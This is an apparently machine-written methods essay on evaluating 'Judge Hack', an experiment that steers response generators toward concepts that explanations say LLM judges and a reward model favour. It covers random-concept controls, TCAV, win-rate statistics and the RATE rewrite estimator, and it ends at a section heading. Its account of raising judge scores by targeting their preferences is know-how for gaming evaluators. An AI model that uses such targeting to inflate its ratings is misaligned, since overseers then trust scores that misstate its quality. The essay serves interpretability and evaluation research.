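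The explanation's concepts did better than random ones in all six pairings, by 10 to 21 points. Against the unmodified response, their advantage ranged from very large to none. Calderon and colleagues write that guided responses are "consistently preferred over vanilla responses", which matches the results for the two LLM judges. But for QRM and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the win rate was 50.1%, or about 199 wins and 198 losses.

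GPT-4o's contrasts look smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro's partly because GPT-4o tied so often. Its choice depended on the order of the responses in 60 to 75% of comparisons, whereas the LLM judges were inconsistent on only 10 to 30% of the original pairs. Two answers from the same generator are probably more alike than two comments from different Reddit users. When GPT-4o chose consistently, it preferred the explanation-guided response 96% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 79% with Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 73% and 38% for random concepts. Because these percentages exclude ties, they cover different queries in each condition and can't replace the win rates, but they suggest that the concepts had a considerable effect on GPT-4o's choices.

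QRM gives each response a finely graded number, so it has almost no ties, but even a tiny difference in reward counts as a full win. The researchers report only wins and losses for QRM, so a win rate near 50% could mean that the rewards barely changed or that large gains on some queries offset large losses on others. The average difference in reward between the guided and unmodified responses would help separate these cases.

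### Why the contrasts disagree

For each judge, the contrast with random concepts is similar for both generators: 20.8 and 19.3 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 10.1 and 11.6 for GPT-4o, and 11.0 and 14.1 for QRM. The contrast with the unmodified response varies much more between generators. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it is 35.9 points with one and 13.4 with the other. Comparing with random concepts seems to remove much of the effect an additional instruction has on a particular generator.

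Adding a line of concepts to the prompt can help or hurt the response, even when the concepts are random. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator, random concepts raised the win rate to 65.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 58.6% for GPT-4o. The extra line may have led GPT-4o-mini to write longer or more careful answers. Some of the random concepts may also have been good advice, since every concept on the list started as an LLM's suggestion for why someone might prefer a response. A tester who looked only at the first row of the table would credit the explanation with a gain of 35.9 points, but 15.1 of those points also appeared with random concepts.

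All three judges preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash's unmodified responses to those it wrote with random concepts. An irrelevant concept can make an answer worse. For example, recipe modification is a concept for food questions, but suggestions for changing a recipe don't help someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps. Flash may have followed such instructions more literally than GPT-4o-mini did, though the experiment doesn't test this.

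The generator can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4o-mini's random-concept responses beat its unmodified ones under both LLM judges but lost to them under QRM. QRM either penalized whatever the extra instruction added or rewarded it too little to offset the harm.

The two contrasts differ most for QRM and Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the explanation beats random concepts by 14.1 points but does no better than the unmodified response. The win rates can't distinguish between two possible reasons. Any list of four concepts may make Flash's answers worse for QRM by about 14 points, with the right concepts making up for the loss, in which case the explanation has found something that QRM rewards. Alternatively, the top-ranked concepts may have no effect because Flash's ordinary answers are already focused, neutral and relevant, while the random concepts make the answers worse by pulling them off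 topic. The explanation would then have identified only harmless concepts, which is a much weaker achievement.

Something similar may have happened to a lesser degree with GPT-4o and the same generator. Replacing random concepts with those from the explanation raised wins from 13.9% to 20.1% and cut losses from 22.4% to 5.3%, so most of the 11.6-point improvement came from losing less often.

The comparison with the unmodified response tests whether these instructions raise a model's scores, and for QRM and Flash they do not. Whether the ranking contains information about the judge is tested by the comparison with random concepts, which favours the top-ranked concepts in every case.

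Even that comparison is indirect, because no judge compared an explanation-guided response with a random-concept response. The 14.1 points are the difference between their win rates against the unmodified response. If both had beaten it every time, the difference would have been zero, even if the judge would always have chosen the explanation-guided response over the random-concept one.

### From the instruction to the verdict

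For Judge Hack to work as intended, the generator has to understand the concept and write a response that shows more of it, and the judge has to respond to that change. The win rate measures these steps together, so a poor result can come from a failure at any of them.

Gemini 1.5 Pro marked the concepts for the regression, so the generator needs to interpret them in roughly the same way. This is harder for "interpretation", which ranks second for Gemini 1.5 Pro on food questions, or "scope management", which ranks second on book and film recommendations, than for relevance. Concealment is among the top four for QRM on safety questions, and a request to "consider" it could mean either explaining how to conceal something or avoiding doing so. The definitions reduce this problem, but the generator still has to choose the direction.

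A correct explanation could look wrong if the generator misinterpreted a concept. The guided response would then differ from the unmodified one in some other way. The annotating model would detect no increase in the intended concept, and the explanation's win rate would probably be close to that of random concepts.

Even a generator that interprets a concept correctly may fail to put more of it into the text. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) introduces PROFILE, a framework for measuring how much factors such as fluency and length influence the preferences of people and LLMs, and shows that LLMs match human preferences more closely when they evaluate text than when they generate it. A model's ability to recognise a quality in existing text is therefore weak evidence that it will produce that quality on request.

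Expertise and depth of knowledge rank near the top for both LLM judges, but an instruction cannot give GPT-4o-mini knowledge it lacks. It can lead the model to include details it would otherwise have left out, which is a real increase in depth, or to use more jargon and a more confident tone. If the judge can't tell these apart, the win rate would go up either way.

The ordinary answer may also leave little room for improvement. If it is already as relevant as it can be, asking for relevance changes nothing. An LLM judge would then often declare a tie, while QRM would choose each answer about half the time, as it did with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The result would be the same whether relevance has a lot of weight in the judge's decisions or none.

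Partial success makes the effect look smaller. Suppose the instruction raises the concept in a share c of the responses, these have a win rate of w, and the rest are no better or worse than before. The overall win rate is

W = 50 + c(w − 50).

If c is 0.5 and w is 70%, the overall win rate W is only 60%. A tester who had measured c could calculate w from W, but only if the instruction affected the verdict solely through the intended concept. The win rates of 36.0 to 65.1% for random concepts suggest that instructions often affected verdicts in other ways too, unless many of those concepts also influenced the judges.

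Only the judge's failure to respond to the concept counts against the explanation. In that case, the new response shows more of the concept, with other properties unchanged, but the judge is no more likely to prefer it. A tester can recognise this only by measuring the concept in the new responses. Calderon and colleagues could have had Gemini mark the new pairs as it marked the old ones, but they do not report doing so. Without those marks, the result for QRM and Flash could come from a failure at any of the three steps.

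There is some reason to expect a weaker response from QRM. The regression predicted Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices best, then GPT-4o's, then QRM's, so the concepts probably miss more of what QRM rewards. The contrasts with 50% follow the same order for both generators, but QRM's contrasts with random concepts are at least as large as GPT-4o's. Only three judges, with such different rates of ties, provide little evidence about whether better predictions lead to more successful instructions.

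Guided responses can also win because of changes outside the four concepts, and the fitted weights allow a rough check. All of the weights are below 0.25, so if a response improved by one step on each of the four concepts and on nothing else, the regression would predict a winning probability below σ(4 × 0.25), or 73%. With GPT-4o-mini as the generator and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, guided responses had a win rate of 85.9%. Either the instruction also improved the responses in other ways, or the regression underestimates how much the four concepts affect this judge's decisions.

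Improvements in other concepts wouldn't necessarily count against the explanation. A request for more depth may also make an answer more informative and comprehensive, and the regression can give those concepts positive weight too. Scoring the new responses on every relevant concept would show whether the regression predicts their higher win rate. If it doesn't, the guided responses must have gained from something that the explanation omits or underestimates.

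Some of the success with the LLM judges is also unsurprising. Relevance is among the top concepts for Gemini 1.5 Pro in several domains, and the judging prompt explicitly asks for relevant information, so a judge that follows its instructions should prefer more relevant answers. The result is informative about whether the judge follows those instructions, but less so about preferences its developers did not ask for. QRM has no such prompt, so it is the more interesting case, but its results are the weakest.

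### An earlier version and the lack of a newer one

Like Judge Hack, the earlier *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) went from explaining a judge to trying to influence it. The researchers defined 29 properties by hand, instead of having an LLM propose them, and used a regression to estimate how much each one influenced the preferences of people and LLMs. According to Calderon and colleagues' summary, people were sensitive to politeness and to whether a response agreed with their own stance, while LLM judges prioritised factuality and safety. For GPT-4, the most influential property was the absence of severe errors.

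Li and colleagues then steered models towards the properties that a judge preferred, by prompting and by training, and the judge's scores went up. When they steered models towards the least preferred properties, the scores went down. The scores shifted by up to 0.59 points on MT-Bench (scale of 1 to 10) and 31.94 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 (scale of 0 to 100).

Judge Hack has no equivalent of this second direction. The direction is useful because an instruction that merely makes the generator try harder should raise scores whichever properties it mentions, so effort alone cannot easily explain a fall. It is less useful when the disliked property is an obvious fault, such as severe errors, because almost any competent judge would lower the score and the fall would reveal little about a particular judge. Properties that one judge likes and another dislikes are more informative.

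Calderon and colleagues presented their work at a conference in November 2025, but the models in Judge Hack date from 2024. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with judges from 2026. In the closest later work, Wedgwood and colleagues explain the decisions of newer judges, but they use existing responses and don't write new ones to match the features.

The results could be stronger or weaker with newer models. A better generator might follow the concepts more closely, which would strengthen the effect, or its ordinary answers might be so good that the concepts add little. A judge less sensitive to position would produce fewer ties, which would move its win rates further from 50% even if it favored the concepts no more than GPT-4o did.

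Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Calderon and colleagues spent about $2,000 on their entire project, and the most expensive part was having Gemini mark the concepts. Because those marks describe the responses, not the judge, researchers could reuse them to explain a new judge. They would collect its choices on the same 3,200 pairs and fit the regression again. They would then need new guided responses, which this time they could mark for the intended concepts before showing them to the judge.

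## What random concepts and unmodified responses control for

Judge Hack compared each guided response with an unmodified one, and used random concepts to estimate how much of the gain came from the instruction itself. To see what each comparison removes, suppose that a guided response's advantage over an unmodified one is a simple sum,

A = I + G + J.

I is the effect of receiving any list of concepts, G is how much these particular concepts improve an answer for judges in general, and J is how much more they improve it for this judge. Real win rates are not exactly additive, because they cannot exceed 100% and ties pull them towards 50%.

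The comparison with the unmodified response measures all of A, so it shows whether the intervention had any net effect, but a positive result could come entirely from I. Responses written with random concepts have their own advantage, I + G′ + J′. Subtracting it from A cancels I and leaves (G − G′) + (J − J′), which is positive only if the explanation's concepts did better than the random ones.

Neither comparison removes side effects specific to the named concept. The invented judge, for example, gives one point for every 50 words. If a model writes 200 words with no instruction, 310 when told to consider tact (the random concept) and 400 when told to consider depth, the scores are 4.0, 6.2 and 8.0. Depth beats both controls even though it plays no part in the score. Random concepts control only for the extra length that any instruction produces, so a tester has to measure the rest or hold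 it constant.

### Random concepts in TCAV

Testing against random concepts comes from work on image classifiers. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes affect how a network recognises zebras, a researcher collects images of striped things and a set of random images. The researcher records the network's activations at one layer for both sets and trains a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side.

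For each zebra image x, the researcher then calculates how fast the network's zebra output h would rise if the activations a(x) moved slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v.

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. A score near 1 means that moving towards stripes raises the zebra output for nearly all of the images, and a score of 0.5 means that it does so for half of them.

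Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, and that vector yields a score. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses. In one layer, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important.

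In that version, the random images only supply the contrast with the concept. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a test closer to Judge Hack's control, in which researchers also train vectors to separate one random set from another. They compare these random vectors' scores with the concept's scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. They use the average random score as the baseline, measuring it instead of assuming it is 0.5, though it is often very close to that. In Judge Hack, the equivalent baseline was often far from 50%.

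A test can include random sets and still use them badly. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) tried TCAV on pairs of concept and class that seem unrelated, such as colour for aprons and texture for great white sharks. The t-test found a significant effect in every layer they tried. They chose the pairs by intuition and acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it identifies sharks. Some of these "false positives" may therefore be real, but a test that never returns a negative result is still of little use.

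Part of the problem is what the t-test asks. If scores vary by 0.1 from run to run, the average of 500 runs has a standard error of only 0.0045, and an average of 0.52 is highly significant. But a random vector may easily score 0.52 or more. It is more informative to ask how often a random concept does at least as well as the named one. Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels among the images, train a vector on the shuffled labels, and repeat this N times. Their p-value is the share of shuffled vectors whose score is at least as far from neutral as the real one:

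p = (1/N) Σₙ 1(|Sₙ| ≥ |S|),

where S is now the score minus 0.5.

On the shark example, before correcting for multiple tests, changing the null distribution cut the rate of positive results from 100% to 60% with TCAV's own sensitivity measure. The rate fell further, from 93% to 13%, with the researchers' alternative measure, which takes a full step towards the concept and records the change in the network's output.

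TCAV counts only the sign of S(x), so when a concept has almost no effect, tiny fluctuations can flip that sign. Some comparisons between responses have the same weakness. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that collecting more examples makes the concept vector more stable but may leave the score just as unstable. The paper replaces the sign with a graded value, Φ(αS(x)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the value rises. An S(x) near zero then counts as about one half.

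QRM's wins and losses have the same problem, and a tester could similarly fix it by averaging the preference probabilities σ(r₁ − r₂) instead of counting wins.

### How Judge Hack chose its random concepts

Every random concept in Judge Hack is a readable property, whereas a random concept in TCAV is a direction fitted to arbitrary images and has no meaning. How well Judge Hack's random concepts work as a control therefore depends on the pool they come from.

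Calderon and colleagues drew the random concepts only from the domain-specific ones, which range in number from 58 for legal questions to 151 for UltraFeedback. The explanation's four concepts could also include any of the 75 shared concepts. In the published rankings, which come from a slightly different fit, shared concepts fill at least 26 of the 32 top-four places across the eight domains for GPT-4o, at least 23 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and at least 20 for QRM.

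Most of the explanation's concepts were therefore broad, while most or all of the random ones were narrow. This difference in breadth could account for part of the 10 to 21 points by which the explanation beat random concepts. That part would reveal little about the judge, because someone who had never seen its verdicts could predict that "be helpful" is better general advice than "consider recipe modification".

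Some random concepts may also be undesirable. The published rankings for individual domains include harmful advice, evasion techniques, ethical blindness and negativity bias. Since the prompt doesn't specify a direction, the generator may display such a property instead of avoiding it. If 8 of the 77 concepts specific to the safety domain were of this kind, about 36% of random sets of four would contain at least one. Whenever such a concept makes a response worse, the explanation's lead over random concepts grows, even though the responses written with the explanation's concepts are no better.

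### Matching the controls to the explanation

A fairer control would match the explanation's concepts in everything except their weight in the judge's decisions. Breadth is the easiest property to match. If the explanation for a domain has three shared concepts and one specific one, the control should have the same mix. For GPT-4o's answers about food, all four leading concepts are shared, so the control would be four other shared concepts, such as clarity, tone, engagement and neutrality, which are a stronger baseline than concepts about recipes.

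In the existing pipeline, Gemini decides which concepts apply to each question, and the tester could use those decisions to filter out irrelevant concepts. The tester would have to filter both the random concepts and Judge Hack's top four. The top four are fixed for a whole domain, so filtering only the random concepts would give the control an advantage on questions where one of the top four does not apply.

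Desirability is harder to control for. A tester could ask people whether an answer with more of a concept would usually be better, pair concepts with similar ratings, and reword every definition to ask for more of the good quality. But if an LLM with the same preferences as the judge supplied the ratings, the controls would be concepts that the judge favors as much as the explanation's concepts. The difference between the two would disappear even if the explanation were right. Ratings from people, or from a model unlike the judge, reduce this risk.

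In their work on TCAV, Kim and colleagues also use closely matched comparisons. They train relative vectors, which separate striped images from dotted and meshed ones instead of from random images. This tests whether stripes in particular affect the network's predictions, since any patterned texture might score higher than a random picture.

A tester could build another control by adapting Pfau and colleagues' shuffling. The tester would shuffle the judge's verdicts among the pairs of responses, refit the regression and take the four concepts with the largest weights. These concepts would carry no information about the judge, but the same procedure would have selected them. That procedure tends to pick concepts that apply to many pairs, because a concept marked zero for most pairs is unlikely to get a weight. Shuffled explanations would therefore match the real one on breadth and relevance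 without anyone rating either. They would not match it on desirability, because shuffled verdicts are as likely to favor a fault as a virtue.

### Low-weight concepts and empty instructions

A ranking also implies that the concepts at the bottom matter little. A purely random draw does not test this directly, so the tester needs concepts that are relevant to the question but have weights near zero. If the judge picks responses guided by the top four concepts over responses guided by these, the ranking's order is informative. Adding a set from the middle of the ranking would make the test stricter, because its win rate should fall between the other two.

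If an explanation gave all the weight to "helpfulness", its synonym "usefulness" would have a low weight but perform like a top concept. To avoid using such a concept as a control, the tester can also require that control concepts have little association with the judge's choices when considered alone.

If the experiment edits existing responses, another control is to have the editing model rewrite a response while keeping all its properties the same, then have the judge compare the rewrite with the original. A 60% win rate for the rewrite would mean that rewriting alone adds ten percentage points, perhaps by making the wording smoother. Comparing two rewrites with each other also cancels this effect. Any rewrite changes something, so the tester should mark the concepts again afterwards.

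Judge Hack generated new responses, so the equivalent control is an extra line in the prompt that mentions no concept, such as a request to think carefully. This would separate I from G′, which random concepts cannot do. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-4o-mini gained 15.1 points from random concepts. If the concept-free line produced the same gain, that would point to the extra line itself as the cause. If it produced no gain, that would suggest that many of the random concepts were good advice.

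### Another judge's top concepts

Different judges have similar explanations. The same four shared concepts, including helpfulness and depth of knowledge, rank highest for both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A model told to consider these concepts will probably write an answer that is better by most standards, which any competent judge will tend to prefer. The explanation could therefore pass both of Judge Hack's comparisons while showing only that the judge prefers good answers.

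To test for more than this, the tester has each judge compare responses guided by its own explanation with responses guided by another judge's. Suppose that judge A gives a win rate of 86% to responses written for A and 80% to those written for B. Judge B gives 69% to responses written for B and 71% to those written for A. A's concepts are better advice for both judges, but they help by 6 points with A and only 2 with B. The difference of 4 points,

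(86 − 80) − (71 − 69) = 4,

is the part that depends on matching the explanation to the judge. The subtraction removes both the general quality of each set of concepts and each judge's general readiness to prefer guided responses.

The cross-judge comparison tests whether an explanation identifies anything specific to that judge, which matters to someone choosing between judges or looking for a flaw in one. An explanation can still be true if the result is zero. If every judge rewards depth, "GPT-4o rewards depth" is a faithful explanation of GPT-4o, though not a very informative one.

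The choice of judges affects how informative the comparison is. In the published rankings by domain, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro share 11 of 32 top-four places, while two random selections would be expected to share fewer than one. QRM shares only 4 with each of them. Its top concepts include neutrality and focus, so pairing it with either LLM judge would produce more distinct instructions. The original experiment already generated all the responses needed. Having each of the three judges assess the other two's guided responses would take another 4,800 comparisons, as many as the original experiment.

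Judges may also share a preference and differ only in its strength. For example, Wedgwood and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers refusals, a preference other LLM judges share to a lesser degree. Guiding a model towards refusal would probably improve its results with several judges, so only the size of the gain would distinguish Claude.

The nearest published comparison is Tie Break, another experiment by Calderon and colleagues. They took ties, meaning pairs where a judge's choice had changed with the order of the responses, and asked an LLM which response better matched four listed concepts. When GPT-4o-mini resolved its own ties, agreement with people rose by 3.5 points with random concepts, 2.2 with concepts from its own explanation, and 5.4 with concepts from the explanation of human preferences. Random concepts thus produced most of the gain seen with the human-preference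 concepts, so the 5.4 points alone would overstate the evidence for that explanation. Tie Break measures agreement with people, so it does not test whether an explanation of GPT-4o-mini is faithful.

### How precise the win rates are

Even a well-chosen control can win or lose by chance. If W and T are the shares of wins and ties, R = W + T/2 is the win rate, and n is the number of independent prompts, the standard error is

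SE = √[(W + T/4 − R²)/n].

For Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini with the explanation's concepts, W is 0.762, T is 0.193 and R is 0.859. With 400 prompts, the standard error of R is about 1.4 percentage points. It is about 2.5 points for QRM and Gemini 1.5 Flash, where R is 0.501 and there are almost no ties. Ties reduce the standard error because each counts as halfway between a win and a loss, so GPT-4o, which has many ties, has small standard errors.

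If the results for the explanation and for random concepts are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The table applies this formula to the published figures.

| Judge | Generator | SE, explanation | SE, random | Gap | SE of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4 | 2.0 | 20.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.9 | 2.0 | 19.3 | 2.8 |
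| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 1.5 | 10.1 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.2 | 1.5 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| QRM | GPT-4o-mini | 2.5 | 2.5 | 11.0 | 3.5 |
| QRM | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.5 | 2.4 | 14.1 | 3.5 |

All six gaps are more than three standard errors from zero. For QRM and Flash, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 21 points, so the sign of the gap is much more certain than its size.

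### Pairing the results by query

The results are not in fact independent, because both kinds of guided response answer the same 400 queries and face the same unmodified responses. When an unmodified response happens to be poor, both will tend to beat it. A paired analysis takes the difference between the two results for each query and calculates the standard error from those differences. If a and b are the two separate standard errors and ρ is the correlation between the results, the standard error of the gap is

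√(a² + b² − 2ρab).

For QRM and Flash, a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it from 3.5 to 2.9 points.

The paper reports only totals, so the correlation is unknown, but the totals limit how much it can affect the standard error. Ignoring the few ties, the standard error ranges from about 1.7 points, if random concepts won only on queries where the explanation's concepts also won, to about 4.6, if the two never won on the same query. The 14.1-point gap is therefore at least three standard errors. For QRM and GPT-4o-mini, the same worst case gives a standard error of 5.0, which puts the 11.0-point gap only 2.2 standard errors from zero. That case is unlikely, but the results for each query are needed to calculate the actual standard error.

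### Domains and repeated random draws

The queries also fall into eight domains of 50, and within a domain every response for a given judge uses the same top four concepts. If those concepts happen to suit travel questions, they will help on many of the 50 at once, so 50 queries provide less information than 50 unrelated tests would. With m queries per domain and a correlation of r between the results within a domain, the variance rises by a factor of

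1 + (m − 1)r.

Even a correlation of 0.02 would nearly double the variance, raising the standard error for QRM and Flash from 3.5 to about 4.9. The 14.1-point gap would then be 2.9 standard errors from zero.

Whether to make this adjustment depends on the claim. If the claim is only about these eight domains, the tester can treat them as fixed and average the results within each. If the claim is that the method works across domains in general, there are only eight independent observations, and the natural test compares the eight gaps with zero. Each gap would be imprecise, with a standard error of nearly 10 points for QRM and Flash. If all eight were positive, a sign test would give p = 0.008. The paper does not report the Judge Hack results by domain.

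Similar reasoning applies to the random concepts. The paper does not specify whether the researchers drew four new concepts for each query or four for each domain. If they drew one set per domain, the control rests on only eight sets, and an unlucky draw could make it look weak. With K sets, n comparisons, a standard deviation of τ between the effects of different sets and σ for the remaining variation, the variance of the random-concept win rate is

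τ²/K + σ²/n.

More queries shrink only the second term. If τ were 10 points and K were 8, the first term would contribute a standard error of 3.5 points, as much as all the sampling error in the QRM gap. Using a new draw for each query makes the first term negligible without extra computation.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual TCAV procedure, which divides a fixed stock of random examples into separate subsets and calculates one score from each. Using more subsets leaves fewer examples in each, which makes the individual vectors noisier. Schnoor and colleagues argue that one vector trained on all the examples can be the better choice. Judge Hack's win rate is an average over comparisons, so it doesn't involve this tradeoff.

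Many random sets also allow a test like that of Pfau and colleagues, in which the tester counts how many sets do at least as well as the explanation. A cautious version adds one to both the count and the number of sets before dividing, so the p-value is never zero. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.05 with 19 random sets and 0.0083 with 119.

### What the threshold of .006 covers

Calderon and colleagues report a threshold of .006 after a Bonferroni correction, but do not state how many tests they counted. Dividing .05 by 8, the number of results for the two LLM judges, gives about .006. Counting all twelve results in the full table, including QRM's, would give about .004. Based on the published totals, the same results pass under either threshold.

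Those tests check whether each win rate is above 50%, so their baseline is the unmodified response. By the standard errors above, the explanation's concepts pass in all four pairings with an LLM judge. They fail in both pairings with QRM, where the 55.1% for GPT-4o-mini is only two standard errors above 50%. Random concepts also pass in two cases, at 65.1% and 58.6%, so passing is not evidence that the explanation chose the right concepts.

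The paper reports no significance tests for the six gaps between the explanation's concepts and random ones, which are the comparisons that test the explanation's choice of concepts. A Bonferroni correction for six tests sets the threshold at .0083, or about 2.6 standard errors, and remains valid even though the gaps share queries and unmodified responses. All six gaps would pass if the simple standard errors in the table were right. The two for QRM are the least secure, because a modest correlation within domains would bring the 11.0-point gap below 2.6 standard errors and leave the 14.1-point gap only just above.

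## Rewriting a response to change one concept

Judge Hack compared responses that a model had written separately. Such responses can differ in the points they make, the examples they use and the facts they get right, and a judge may react to any of these differences. An edited copy of a response keeps most of these features the same. For example, if a tester makes an answer about storing cooked rice more polite, the copy still gives the same advice in the same order, which leaves fewer possible reasons for a change in its score.

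Editing also works when the original responses already have plenty of a concept, because the tester can remove it from those responses and add it to ones that lack it.

A test needs hundreds or thousands of edits, so researchers usually have an LLM make them. LLMs tend to change more than the prompt asks. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, gave GPT-4o film reviews full of typos and asked it to change whether each review began with a vowel. It also corrected the typos. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o removed the opening "It" and fixed the spelling, and a reward model's score for the review rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone who compared only these two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers the reward model's score.

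### The effect that RATE estimates

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. Let W be 1 if a response has the concept and 0 if it does not. For a prompt X, let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of a response that are identical except for the concept, and let R be the reward. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

Since everything except the concept stays fixed, this is a direct effect. Reber and colleagues also define the average effect over responses that have the concept (W = 1), called the ATT, and over those that lack it (W = 0), called the ATU. The two can differ because, for example, removing helpfulness might lower a reward model's score more than adding it raises the score. The tester therefore has to decide which average the explanation describes.

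A dataset contains only one of the two versions of each response. The naive estimator, as Reber and colleagues call it, does not account for this problem. It subtracts the average reward of responses without the concept from the average reward of responses with it. The 1.2-point gap between deep and shallow answers under the length-only judge was such an estimate, although the true effect of depth was zero.

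The single-rewrite estimator has an LLM supply the missing version. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y that sets the concept to w. For a response that lacks the concept, the estimate is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, y),

and for one that has it, R(x, y) − R(x, Re(y, 0)). Each difference compares a text that the LLM has been through with one that it has not, so corrected typos count as part of the effect.

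RATE rewrites the rewrite, changing the concept back, and leaves the original out of the comparison. For a response that lacks the concept, the estimate is

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)),

and for one that has it,

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)).

The ATU is the average of the first expression, and the ATT is the average of the second. The ATE is the average of the ATU and ATT, weighted by the number of responses in each group. In the example above, the second rewrite put "It" back at the start and kept the corrected spelling. Both rewrites had a reward of −5.6, so RATE's estimate for this review is 0, while the single-rewrite estimate is −2.0.

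### When rewriting errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide a response into the concept W, the properties Z that the LLM never alters (such as the topic), and the properties ξ that it may alter by accident (such as spelling).

The first assumption is that a rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from a distribution that doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typos always or only sometimes, as long as it does so equally often when adding the concept and when removing it. The second is that the accidental changes add to the reward separately from everything else:

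R = R₁(x, W, Z) + R₂(x, ξ).

If ξ′ and ξ″ are the draws in the two rewrites, the expected difference for one response is

R₁(x, 1, z) + E[R₂(x, ξ′)] − R₁(x, 0, z) − E[R₂(x, ξ″)].

Because ξ′ and ξ″ have the same distribution, the two expectations are equal and cancel. What remains is the effect of the concept.

Suppose a reward model starts from 5 points, adds 1 if the response is polite and subtracts 0.5 for each typo. An LLM rewrites a curt response that contains four typos, and it fixes all four on the first pass.

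| Version | Polite | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 4 | 3 |
| Rewrite | yes | 0 | 6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | no | 0 | 5 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 6 − 3 = 3, and RATE's estimate is the correct one, 6 − 5 = 1. For a polite original with four typos, the three rewards are 4, 5 and 6. The single-rewrite estimate is then 4 − 5 = −1, while RATE's is again 6 − 5 = 1.

The single-rewrite errors have opposite signs in the two groups, so they can also cancel. If p₀ and p₁ are the shares of responses without and with the concept, and g₀ and g₁ are the average rewards that those groups gain from accidental changes, the error in the single-rewrite ATE is

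p₀g₀ − p₁g₁.

When there are equal numbers of curt and polite originals and all of them have four typos, the single-rewrite estimate has no error. If only the curt originals have typos, the estimate is 2, and if only the polite ones do, it is 0. RATE gives 1 in every case. The single-rewrite method is therefore least reliable when the original texts with and without the concept differ in quality, which is common in real data.

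### When they do not cancel

An LLM usually makes an answer longer when it adds depth and shorter when it removes depth, which violates the first assumption. For example, the length-only judge gives one point for every 50 words, and an LLM might write deep versions of 300 words and shallow versions of 220.

| Version | Depth | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | low | 200 | 4.0 |
| Rewrite | high | 300 | 6.0 |
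| Rewrite of the rewrite | low | 220 | 4.4 |

The single-rewrite estimate is 2.0 and RATE's is 1.6, although depth has no direct effect on this judge. RATE removed the effect of the 20 words that the LLM adds in either direction, but kept the effect of the 80 that it adds only with depth. RATE's estimate may be a fair estimate of the total effect of depth, but not of the direct effect.

The second assumption can fail too. Suppose a reward model adds one point for politeness only when a text has no typos, and every original has several. Making the originals polite without fixing the typos would not change their scores, so the true effect is 0. RATE compares two rewrites that are both free of typos, so it estimates the effect as 1. It measures how the concept affects the scores of rewritten texts, which may differ from how it affects the scores of the texts the judge normally evaluates.

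To check whether the errors cancel, Reber and colleagues suggest building a series of datasets in which the concept is more and more strongly correlated with another property. If the estimate changes across these datasets, the errors are not cancelling. This check would catch the typo problem in the single-rewrite method but miss the problem with depth and length, because RATE's estimate would be 1.6 for any mixture of deep and shallow originals. To catch errors that depend on the direction of the rewrite, the tester has to compare the two rewrites on length and other likely side effects.

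### Synthetic tests of RATE

In the first experiment, the researchers added typos only to the film reviews that start with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with a reward model called FsfairX. An opening vowel should have almost no effect on the reward. As the share of misspelt words increased, both the naive and the single-rewrite estimates became more negative, as the formula above predicts when p₁g₁ grows and g₀ stays near zero. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

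In the second, a sentiment classifier replaced the reward model. The researchers drew about 9,000 reviews in eleven mixtures. Across these, the share of long reviews rose from 50 to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50 to 0% among negative ones. Length itself should hardly affect a judgement of sentiment, but the naive estimate changed sharply with the mixture. Both rewriting methods gave values near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the correlation grew, while RATE's did not.

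A third experiment used 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of helpfulness and complexity. The researchers estimated the effect of helpfulness on the reward model ArmoRM while making helpful responses increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate rose, and RATE's changed the least of the three estimates. The true effect is unknown, so this result shows that RATE is insensitive to the correlation between the two attributes, but not that its estimate is accurate.

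### RATE on real reward models

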